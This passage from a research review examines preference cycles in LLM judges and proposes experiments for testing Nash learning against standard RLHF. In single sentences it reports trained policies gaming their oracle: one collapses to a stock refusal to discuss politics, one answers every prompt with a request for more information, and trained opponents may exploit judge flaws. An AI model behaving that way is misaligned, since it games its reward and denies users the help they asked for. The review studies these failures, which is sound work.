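Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on Google's Gemma-3-4B after training the model on example answers. The oracle was a pairwise judge built from the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They compared Nash Prox with Online DPO and Online IPO, but left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take about a thousand GPU-hours. A separate, much larger judge, Gemma-3-27B, then compared the trained models on new prompts. The table shows how often the row model beat the column model.

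| | Online DPO | Online IPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | 53.4% | 56.3% | 94.3% |
| Online DPO | | 52.8% | 93.3% |
| Online IPO | | | 93.6% |

The table contains no cycle. Nash Prox beat all three other models, Online DPO beat the remaining two, and Online IPO beat the starting model. Every margin is larger than its 99.9% confidence interval, which is at most 1.7 points either way. The win rates among the three trained models fit the Bradley-Terry model almost exactly. Adding the log-odds of Nash Prox beating Online DPO to those of Online DPO beating Online IPO gives a predicted win rate of 56.2% for Nash Prox over Online IPO, and the observed rate is 56.3%.

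Online DPO diverged in the same paper's artificial cyclic games, but here it beat Online IPO, which is designed to find the Nash policy. That would be expected if the Gemma judge's preferences were nearly transitive, although the two experiments also differ in many other ways. The authors attribute Nash Prox's lead over Online IPO to its extra regularisation, which could help whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

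Win rates between models can't reveal cycles among responses, and the main text of the paper gives no cycle rate for the Gemma-2-2B judge. An ordinary training log would not provide one either, because Nash Prox samples only two responses per prompt. Published cycle rates come mainly from studies of judges used for evaluation.

### Cycles and ties on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) conducted the most detailed of these studies, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took answers from 20 language models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval and had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare them. For each pair of answers, they asked the judge twice in each order and averaged the four probabilities.

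Their main measure is the percentage of instructions on which a judge's verdicts on three models are non-transitive. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. If A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, the verdicts count as non-transitive, although they contain no cycle. The table shows the results for four sets of models, with and without this allowance for ties.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
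|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, inconsistency was most common when all three models were of similar quality. In the conference version, Xu and colleagues report similar trends for other judges and datasets. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo only if ties count.

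Position bias can explain this contrast. Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and appearing first adds 4 to an answer's log-odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the top answer beats the middle one 52.0% of the time, the middle beats the bottom equally often, and the top beats the bottom 55.8% of the time. The measure records two ties and a win, which counts as non-transitive even though the judge's preferences follow a simple ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to behave similarly. The order of the answers affected its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging over both orders left many probabilities close to one half. *TrustJudge* (2025) also traces most of the inconsistencies it found to ties.

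Xu and colleagues also use a continuous measure. They predict the win probability for each pair in a triple from the other two pairs, using the Bradley-Terry rule for adding log-odds, and calculate how far the prediction is from the judge's actual probability. This measure detects any departure from the Bradley-Terry model, so a high value is not evidence of a cycle.

To separate position bias from other causes, Xu and colleagues looked for instructions on which the judge gave the same verdict for all three pairs, whichever answer came first. For the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo did so on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of those 217 was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. They conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and suggest that the judge's criteria may work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are close in quality.

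One case is weak support for that idea. But keeping only the stable verdicts also removes many close comparisons, where trade-offs between criteria would be most likely to matter. Without the allowance for ties, 22 of the 588 unstable instructions were still non-transitive. Averaging cancels a simple bonus for the first position, so these cases must come from random variation between calls, a more complicated bias or real trade-offs.

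Changing the instructions to the judge helped little. Giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist reduced the number of non-transitive cases from 68 to 64. Asking it to reason in writing before deciding made its verdicts less sensitive to the order of the responses but raised the number of non-transitive cases to 153.

### Rankings that depend on the opponent

Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as AlpacaEval's fixed opponent and got 20 different rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them. On average, 61% kept their position between any two rankings. The opponent could change which of two models ranked higher. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-3-70B (68% vs. 67%), but worse against Claude 3 Opus (68% vs. 72%).

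Still, the full table of win rates contained no cycle among the 20 models. A cycle appeared only when Xu and colleagues made a single call per comparison, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B then beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The changes in ranking therefore reflect sampling error or failures of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without a cycle.

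As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model is paired with every other. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results and compare the ranking with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes.

| Ranking method | Spearman correlation with human ranking | Kendall correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
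| Fixed opponent, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The Kendall correlation between two rankings of 20 models depends on how many of the 190 pairs of models they put in the same order. With a fixed opponent, correcting for length reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 35 to 17. Keeping the correction and replacing the fixed opponent with a round-robin had a much smaller effect, reducing the number from 17 to 13.

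Averaging over many opponents makes the tournament's ranking less dependent on any one of them, but a ranking can't show a cycle. Xu and colleagues also propose a version that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength. It uses about log₂ M opponents for a leaderboard of M models, and its rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full tournament's did.

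### Rates for other judges

Tripathi and colleagues measured intransitivity on UltraFeedback. They also name HelpSteer2, which has only two responses per prompt, but report no rate for it. They counted a case as intransitive whenever A beat B, B beat C and A did not beat C, so if the judge could declare ties, some of these cases may be ties between A and C.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. It left out triples in which one answer won the first two comparisons, since these can't form a cycle. Its cycle rates are therefore higher than they would be as shares of all triples.

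| Study | Judge | Material | Intransitive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |
| | Llama 3 70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama 3.1 70B | Coherence of summaries | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | Coherence of summaries | 1.4% |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | Coherence of summaries | 2.2% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | Coherence of summaries | 4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
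| | Llama 4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |

The studies count different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable. All the rates are below the 25% that random verdicts would produce in a simple count of triples. In the UltraFeedback test, the larger Llama model was more consistent. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, GPT-4o was more consistent than the newer Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5.

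The strongest evidence on models released in 2026 comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. It tested seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders under four wordings. In nearly all cases, the paper rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from one ranking with random noise. The test detects failures of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without cycles. The paper gives one example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

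The newer models' choices did not consistently take fewer rankings to describe. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for moral dilemmas, populations and half-lives, but jokes required a mixture equivalent to about three equally weighted rankings. Qwen 3.6 35B needed one ranking for jokes but nearly three for moral dilemmas. These models are well behind the strongest available in late 2026, which could have lower cycle rates.

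### Noise or trade-offs

Many researchers treat a judge's cycles as errors to remove. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found at least one cycle in 64% of GPT-4o's sets of comparisons on HumanEval, a programming test, and in 38% on MATH, a mathematics test. Each set covered ten responses, which contain 120 triples. If the triples were independent, a rate of only about 0.85% per triple would produce the 64% figure. Gupta and Kumar's results also combine a low rate per triple with a high rate per document. For coherence, fewer than 5% of triples were circular, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular triple.

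Hu and colleagues combine the verdicts of several judges, then remove the set of comparisons with the smallest total weight that breaks every cycle. Finding this set exactly can take too much computation, so they use an approximation. They tested the method by choosing the best of ten responses from Qwen2-72B. With three small judges, removing cycles raised the average score on five benchmarks from 54.87 to 56.05. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, it raised the score from 53.07 to 55.02. They also report better rankings of models and better results when they used the method to select training data.

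These gains support the noise explanation, but four of the five benchmarks have answers that are right or wrong. A judge that puts three programs in a cycle has either made a mistake or expressed a preference unrelated to whether they work. The theory behind the method also assumes that a true order exists and that each judge gets any given comparison right more than half the time. The proof can't show that a cycle is noise, because assuming a true order already excludes real cycles.

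Gupta and Kumar found no consistent benefit from removing cycles when they ranked the eight summarisation systems by coherence and checked the results against human ratings. Compared with ranking by win rate, exact cycle removal put one more pair of systems in the right order for one judge and one fewer for another, and made no difference for the other two. The cycles were probably too rare to affect the overall ranking much.

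*ELSPR* (2025) treats non-transitive preferences as noise and removes them from the data used to train judges. This may make a judge more reliable for ranking models, but it would also make the judge a poor oracle for testing Nash learning, because training would make it less likely to reproduce any real cycles in the original data.

Other researchers think that some cycles reflect real trade-offs. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links intransitive judgments to search queries for which a document can be relevant in several valid ways. It also reports that smaller models make more of these judgments, which fits the view that cycles are noise. Zhang and colleagues also relied on the trade-off view when they built cyclic datasets for the General Preference Model, but they chose the criterion for each pair themselves.

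*Multiple latent orderings* explains a judge's cycles as mixtures of consistent rankings, and these mixtures often predicted choices on new pairs better than a single ranking did. But mixtures also appeared on questions with factual answers. In some of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver was third by population among 50 cities, while in the main one it was 41st. A pattern can therefore be stable and predictable without reflecting a trade-off in values.

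### Finding out what a judge's cycle means

Swapping the order of the responses is the easiest check. If a cycle disappears when the experimenter averages over both orders, position bias probably caused it. Researchers should report ties separately, because a judge with a clear ranking but strong position bias can otherwise appear intransitive.

Repeating the query helps identify random errors, but a judge set to give its most likely answer will mostly repeat its answers, including the mistakes. Rewording the question is a better test. In *Multiple latent orderings*, the choices departed significantly from a single ranking even within each fixed wording and order, so changes in wording or order cannot explain all the inconsistency.

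Repeating the test with other judges can reveal mistakes that only one model makes. If two judges chose at random, the same three responses would form a cycle in the same direction for both with probability 1/32. The direction matters because judges can agree about which cases are difficult without agreeing on the answers. Gupta and Kumar found, in a separate test where judges scored each summary individually, that different judges tended to be unreliable on the same documents. Judges may also share a bias, so even a cycle that several of them reproduce could be an error.

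Tripathi and colleagues show that such a bias can easily affect pairwise verdicts. They rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The judge then reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the responses directly, and in about 9% when it scored each one separately. If different stylistic features decided different pairs, the judge's preferences could form a stable cycle unrelated to quality.

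Comparing the judge with people is the only direct way to find out whether a cycle matters to users. If most people share all three of the judge's preferences in a cycle, reversing any one of them to create a ranking makes the judge agree with people less, but if people's majority preferences form a ranking, reversing the right one makes the judge agree with them more. There is some reason to expect judges to differ from people, since *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that language models' moral decisions often did not fit any ranking of moral principles, and it cites recent evidence that human moral judgments are transitive. An algorithm that correctly finds the Nash policy for a cyclic judge may therefore be learning to balance preferences that no group of people holds.

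## Experimental designs that could refute the claims

An experiment can count against a claim about cycles only if the claim predicts a result that would be unlikely without cycles. Many experiments so far could not do this, because their oracles contained no cycles or because they changed several things at once. Better designs mostly require different oracles and controls, not new algorithms.

### A test for each claim

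| | Representation claim | Optimisation claim | Benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A pairwise model reproduces a known cycle on new prompts | Exploitability falls close to zero when preferences are cyclic | A model trained on people's cyclic preferences serves them better than one trained on the best scalar fit |
| Oracle | A formula with a planted cycle | A formula with no Condorcet winner | People whose majorities form a confirmed cycle |
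| Control | A Bradley-Terry model with the same base model and data | The same algorithm with a transitive oracle | The same algorithm with the best scalar fit |
| Measure | Accuracy on all three pairs in each cycle | Exploitability of the final policy | Judgments by new people, reported for each person |
| Result that would count against it | Accuracy no higher than a ranking could reach | Exploitability stays high or keeps rising and falling | No difference, or the same difference on prompts without cycles |
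| Status | Run on constructed data; a test on new prompts is a proposal | Run in small games; a test on language models is a proposal | A proposal |

A test of the representation claim should hold out whole prompts, because splitting one cycle's pairs between training and test sets can't test generalisation. The planted cycle could depend on format, with lists beating short paragraphs, short paragraphs beating long ones, and long ones beating lists. A scalar model can get at most two thirds of these comparisons right, or five sixths if the test adds a response that beats all three. With that response included, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports that accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as models learned to pick the dominant response, and then from 75% towards 100% as they learned the cycle. Repeating the test on new prompts would show whether models can learn the rule behind a cycle.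 Researchers should also train the pairwise model on labels from a scalar reward model. If it still produces just as many cycles, it didn't learn them from the data.

An oracle with a harmless cycle would be a useful extra control for the optimisation claim. *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (2024), which tests how well language models choose between options after seeing comparisons, includes suitable preferences. One option beats each of the other four 80% of the time in an easy version and 60% in a hard one, while those four form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning and reward maximisation should both always choose the top option. If a Nash method's lead over reward maximisation is as large here as it is when the best options form a cycle, the lack of a Condorcet winner in that case did not cause the lead.

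### An oracle with adjustable cyclicity

The next design is a proposal that borrows its scoring rule from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. The oracle compares two responses by the formula

log-odds that y beats y′ = (1 − λ)(r(y) − r(y′)) + λ c(y, y′)

Here r is a scalar reward, c is a purely cyclic term, and λ runs from 0 to 1. The paper's own λ controls how the weights change during training, so varying it doesn't test the effect of a more cyclic oracle.

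Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The cyclic term adds 2 to the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The formula then gives

- A over B: (1 − λ) + 2λ = 1 + λ
- B over C: (1 − λ) + 2λ = 1 + λ
- A over C: 2(1 − λ) − 2λ = 2 − 4λ

A always beats B, and it beats C when λ is below 0.5, so A is the Condorcet winner in that range. When λ is above 0.5, C beats A and there is no Condorcet winner. The table shows the results without a KL penalty.

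| λ | A beats B, and B beats C | C beats A | Nash policy | Exploitability of "always A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 11.9% | Always A | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77.7% | 26.9% | Always A | 0 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 50.0% | A at least half the time, otherwise C | 0 |
| 0.6 | 83.2% | 59.9% | A 43.5%, B 12.9%, C 43.5% | 9.9 points |
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 73.1% | A 37.6%, B 24.7%, C 37.6% | 23.1 points |
| 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% | One third each | 38.1 points |

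A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks A first for every λ below 1, so reward maximisation always answers A. The last column therefore shows how much less exploitable a perfect Nash method would be than reward maximisation. This advantage should be zero up to λ = 0.5 and grow from there. Any advantage at λ = 0 has a cause other than cycles, such as regularisation or better tuning. If the advantage is no larger at λ = 0.75 than at λ = 0, the claim that it comes from handling cycles is wrong.

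Head-to-head win rates, which many papers report, can't measure the protection against strong opponents that Nash learning is supposed to provide. Above the threshold, the Nash policy wins exactly half its contests against every mixture of A, B and C, including "always A". A head-to-head test at λ = 0.75 would therefore show a tie between the two methods, although C beats "always A" 73% of the time. If a Nash-trained model beats a reward-trained one by 60% to 40% under a cyclic oracle, the reward-trained model probably gives some responses that are simply worse.

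Measuring how much the two policies differ would also be misleading, because just above the threshold the Nash policy switches from "always A" to a nearly equal mixture of A and C, even though "always A" loses to C by only a tiny margin. A KL penalty smooths this jump. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.05, the penalised Nash policy at λ = 0.5 gives A about 63% of the time, B 6% and C 31%. The results of an experiment with a penalty should therefore bend gradually around the threshold.

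The threshold is g/(g + k), where g is the reward gap between the best and worst responses and k is the cyclic term. In the example, this is 2/(2 + 2), or one half. If the cycle is reversed, so that the cyclic term favours C over B, B over A and A over C, the example's threshold falls to one third. Real prompts have different reward gaps and so different thresholds, so researchers should plot the advantage against the share of prompts that have no Condorcet winner among the responses the policies produce.

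A general measure of cyclicity can't replace this count. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) compares the size of the cyclic part of a game with the size of the transitive part, and its measure exceeds one when the cyclic part is large. In the example above, the cyclic part of the log-odds becomes larger than the transitive part, measured by sum of squares, at λ ≈ 0.41, even though A still beats both other responses there.

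A researcher could apply the design to a language model by taking r from an existing reward model and letting c depend on format, as in the planted cycle of lists and paragraphs. The starting model must produce all three formats reasonably often, or the cycle will never appear in training. Changing λ also changes how decisive the oracle is. In the example, the average size of the log-odds is 1.33 at λ = 0, 1.0 at λ = 0.5 and 2.0 at λ = 1. Multiplying all the scores at each λ by a suitable constant removes this difference without moving the threshold.

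### The matched scalar control

A second proposal starts from any cyclic oracle and builds the closest scalar version of it. The researcher samples responses to each prompt, asks the cyclic oracle about every pair, and fits Bradley-Terry rewards to the answers. Every training method then runs twice, once with each oracle. The effect of cycles is the difference between two gains:

(Nash method's gain over the scalar method with the cyclic oracle) − (the same gain with the scalar oracle)

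Each gain is a reduction in exploitability, measured under the oracle that supplied the training signal. Practical methods combine several design choices, as Tsai and colleagues note of Direct Nash Optimization. These choices affect both gains, so their effects should largely cancel when the gains are compared. They cancel less fully in existing oracle swaps because those compare separately trained oracles.

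The scalar version can be much less decisive than the original. At λ = 0.75, the best fit to the three-response example gives A a 54% win rate against B and 58% against C, compared with 85% and 27% in the original. A method might learn less from the scalar oracle just because its preferences are weaker. A third oracle can rule this out by keeping the size of every majority in the original but reversing the result between A and C. A then beats B 85% of the time, B beats C 85% of the time and A beats C 73% of the time. This oracle is as decisive as the cyclic one, but A is a Condorcet winner. If the Nash method's extra gain appears only with the cyclic oracle, cycles are the best explanation.

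*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this kind of test. Its method, PROSPER, was used to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a judge that compares responses on each checklist item. PROSPER focuses on the item where the policy does worst and on the opponents that are strongest against it, with a penalty that keeps those opponents close to the starting model. The judge's preferences contained cycles. Replacing the strong opponents with the starting model itself lowered the Arena-Hard score from 49.2 to 47.6 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 55.4% to 51.2%. The strong opponents therefore seem to have helped, but the experiment was not rerun with a transitive judge, so the same benefit might have appeared without any cycles.

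A fair test would also refit the scalar reward model in every round. Swamy and colleagues point out that standard methods might find the Nash policy on average if they collect fresh comparisons from the current policy often enough. Each new fit rewards whatever beats the current policy, so a series of scalar models can follow a cycle that no single one can represent. If this baseline reached the same exploitability as the Nash method, developers could handle cycles without a pairwise model. In their control tasks, Swamy and colleagues updated the reward model continuously and used the same optimiser and network sizes for both methods, so only the source of the reward differed. Running that comparison with cyclic preferences would be a natural next step.

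Several other conditions have to be equal. Researchers should compare policies with the same measured KL divergence from the starting model, because using the same β doesn't make the regularisation equal, as the second section showed. Gölz and colleagues likewise give RLHF and Nash learning the same limit on KL divergence in their theoretical comparison. Response length should match too, or the evaluation should correct for it. The methods also need the same limit on oracle queries, because comparing five responses in all pairs takes ten queries, while scoring each one takes five.

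Differences in tuning budgets are easy to overlook. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, every method had three possible learning rates and three KL penalties, and Nash-MD also had five values for its mixture with the reference policy. A full search would cover nine combinations for the standard RLHF baseline and 45 for Nash-MD. If all the combinations were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 45 would still score about 0.7 points higher, on average, than the best of nine.

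### Cyclic oracles built from reward models

Researchers who have only scalar reward models can still build an oracle with cyclic preferences. They assign one reward model to each simulated person, let each person vote on every pair of responses, and count the votes. They must combine votes rather than scores, because an average of scores is itself a scalar reward. The oracle can return the majority's choice or the share of people who prefer each response. Both versions have the same cycles, but the share matches the usual definition of preference in Nash learning.

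*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* uses an oracle of this type. The oracle combines five reward models trained on HelpSteer2's human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and returns the share of the models that score one response above the other. The paper reports a check for cycles among 20 responses to each validation prompt, five from each of four models, which found at least one cycle on 57% of the prompts.

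That check is essential, but a count of the prompts with no Condorcet winner is more informative, because a cycle can affect which response is best only on those prompts. *Back to Blackwell* reports both figures for its judge. Researchers should also repeat the count during training, since the policy's responses change and the cycles may disappear.

The same experiment shows why the scalar baseline needs to match the oracle. Nash-MD beat RLOO, a standard RLHF method, in 60.7% of comparisons. But RLOO was trained on the average of the five scores, while the oracle counted votes. An average gives more influence to reward models with larger scores, so RLOO had a different target even on prompts with no cycles. RLOO eventually converged to a stock apology for being unable to discuss politics. A matched baseline would use a single scalar model fitted to the votes.

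*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger set of simulated users. Its dataset has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from strong language models, and ten reward models scored every response. Each simulated user's preferences come from a randomly weighted sum of the ten scores. One setting controls how much users differ, ranging from each user following a single reward model to all users having nearly the same preferences.

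A weighted sum gives each response a single number, so no individual user can have cyclic preferences, although the majority preferences of a population can still be cyclic. The scores are public, so anyone could count the majority cycles without running a model. The important cycles are those that leave a prompt with no Condorcet winner, and they could occur on only about half of the prompts. Zollo and colleagues report that on the rest, a majority of users had the same first choice, which therefore beats every other response. To train a policy with these simulated users, a researcher would have to score the policy's new responses with the ten reward models and repeat the count.

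### Claims about people who disagree

Testing a claim that a method serves people with different preferences requires outcomes for each person or group, but not a preference cycle. The researcher can use prompts on which majority preferences form a ranking, train each method on the same votes, and measure how satisfied each simulated person is with the result.

The three-colour example from the first section shows that winning a majority isn't enough. Nash learning chooses blue, which three people rank first and two rank last. Standard RLHF chooses red, which two rank first and three rank second. If each person values a first choice at 1, a second at 0.5 and a third at 0, red has a total value of 3.5 and blue has 3.

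| Choice | Average satisfaction | Least satisfied person |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (Nash learning) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Red (standard RLHF) | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Standard RLHF does better on both measures, although most people prefer blue. If a second choice were worth only 0.1, red's average would fall to 0.46 and blue would have the higher average. The result depends on how strongly people prefer one response to another, which a count of votes can't measure. Simulated users built from reward models are convenient here because they have a known score for every response.

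Average win rates can hide the same problem. Suppose 60% of users prefer a new model's answers 70% of the time, and the other 40% prefer them only 20% of the time. The overall win rate is 50%, the same as if every user preferred the new model's answers half the time. Horwitz and colleagues make a similar criticism of Nash learning and propose training that gives more weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, this improved safety results, including on types of harm held out from training, with no statistically significant drop in the preference win rate. Improvements like these don't depend on preference cycles.

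*PAFO* (2026), which aims to make personalised reward models fairer across users, simulates 100 users by mixing ten reward models. It also has a set of 500 users of five types, each with a different taste in style. An experiment on heterogeneous preferences could reuse these populations and report the results for the worst-served users or types. The claim would fail if those users did no better than under standard training at the same KL divergence.

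If the Nash method succeeds, two controls would help explain why. One is a scalar model fitted to the majority ranking, which would choose blue in the example without any game. The other is a separate scalar reward model for each user. If either control does as well as the Nash method, handling the disagreement between users did not require game theory.

Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) tests personalised training with real participants and pairs each with a simulated twin, which is GPT-4o given the participant's demographic details and a description of their values. In one condition, the twin reads the participant's conversations with four models and ranks the models. In the other, it holds its own conversations first. This design can show whether conclusions drawn from simulated users also hold for the real participants.

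### Training an opponent

Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, which nobody can calculate exactly for a language model. Researchers can approximate this opponent by freezing the policy under test and training a second model to beat it, using the oracle's preferences as the reward. Because the first policy no longer changes, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The final measurement should use new prompts and fresh samples from both models.

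Zhang, Yu and colleagues consider a full search for the best opponent infeasible for today's large models, but in *Back to Blackwell* the search would have to be part of the training loop. An evaluation needs only one or a few extra training runs for each policy. Their approximation uses a KL penalty, which makes the best opponent a reweighted version of the reference policy. A researcher can estimate that opponent without training by sampling responses from the reference and giving more weight to those that beat the policy, but this misses strong responses that the reference rarely produces.

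A weak opponent makes a policy look less exploitable than it is. At λ = 0.75 in the worked example, the best reply to "always A" is C, which wins 73% of the time. An opponent that chooses equally between A and C wins 62%, so it reveals only half of the policy's exploitability. An equal mixture of all three responses wins 46% and reveals none of it.

The round-robin tournament in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* shows how much this can matter in practice. The paper's method trains one model as both a Leader, which answers the prompt, and a Follower, which revises the Leader's answer. The table shows how often the oracle preferred Nash-MD's answer to each opponent's.

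| Opponent | Nash-MD's win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.1% |
| RLOO | 60.7% |
| Leader | 49.7% |
| Follower, revising the Leader's answer | 40.6% |

Nash-MD's results against the Follower put its exploitability, without KL penalties, at no less than 9.4 points, although it seems almost impossible to exploit when judged by the first three opponents alone. The true figure could be higher, because the Follower was trained against the Leader rather than Nash-MD.

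In a separate test, the Follower revised Nash-MD's own answers, and the oracle preferred the revisions 60.0% of the time. That figure does not measure exploitability, because the Follower received each answer before responding. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees the other's choice first can win every time, even against the Nash policy. In a valid test, the opponent may have access to the policy but not to the response sampled from it.

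Before relying on a trained opponent, researchers should test it on a policy with a known weakness. If a model always answers with a list and the oracle prefers long paragraphs to lists, the opponent should learn to write long paragraphs. Training several opponents from different starting points also helps, with the same budget for every policy under test and the strongest opponent's result reported. A high win rate for the opponent refutes the claim that training found the Nash policy. A low win rate is weaker evidence for the claim, because a better opponent might exist. When the oracle is a trained model, researchers should read some of the winning answers, since the opponent may have found a flaw in the oracle.

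### Round-robin tests with new human judges

The benefit claim can be tested only with human judges. The experiment would start with prompts for which human majority preferences form a confirmed cycle among the best responses. Researchers would train a Nash method and a scalar method, each on both those preferences and the matched scalar version, and then train an opponent against each resulting model. People who did not contribute to the training data would compare responses from every pair of models, making enough judgments to detect small majorities.

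*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* and *Back to Blackwell* each report round-robin results judged by the same oracle used for training. These results measure how well a method satisfied its oracle, whose preferences may differ from people's. In an ablation in the Stackelberg paper, the setting whose preference scores stood out produced a model that answered every prompt with a short request for more information.

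Researchers also need to decide what counts as a benefit. In the three-person group from the first section, "always A" gives one person their first choice, another their second and the third their last. The equal mixture gives each person each outcome a third of the time. If all three value first, second and third choices in the same way, average satisfaction is identical. Nash learning can still help by sharing disappointment more evenly or by making it harder for a rival model to win over most users. But even without Nash learning, disappointment may even out across prompts, because different people may lose out on different ones. Researchers would have to track each person's satisfaction over many prompts to find out.

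The benefit claim would be doubtful if new judges saw no advantage on prompts with confirmed cycles, or saw an equally large advantage on prompts with a Condorcet winner. A thorough search that found no stable cycles among people's favourite responses would also count against it, because the methods would have no cycles to handle.

The table shows which claims each type of oracle can refute. The last column covers the separate claim that a method serves people who disagree.

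| Oracle | Representation | Optimisation | Benefit | Serving people who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scalar reward model | No | Only for transitive preferences | No | No |
| Average score of several reward models | No | Only for transitive preferences | No | Only with results for each simulated person |
| Formula with a planted or adjustable cycle | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the formula describes separate groups |
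| Votes of several reward models | Yes, if cycles occur | Yes, if some prompts have no Condorcet winner | No | Yes, for simulated people |
| Pairwise model or language model judge | Yes, if its cycles are stable | Yes, if some prompts have no Condorcet winner | No | No |
| People not involved in training | Yes, if their cycles are stable | Rarely, because training an opponent takes too many judgments | Yes | Yes, with results for each person or group |
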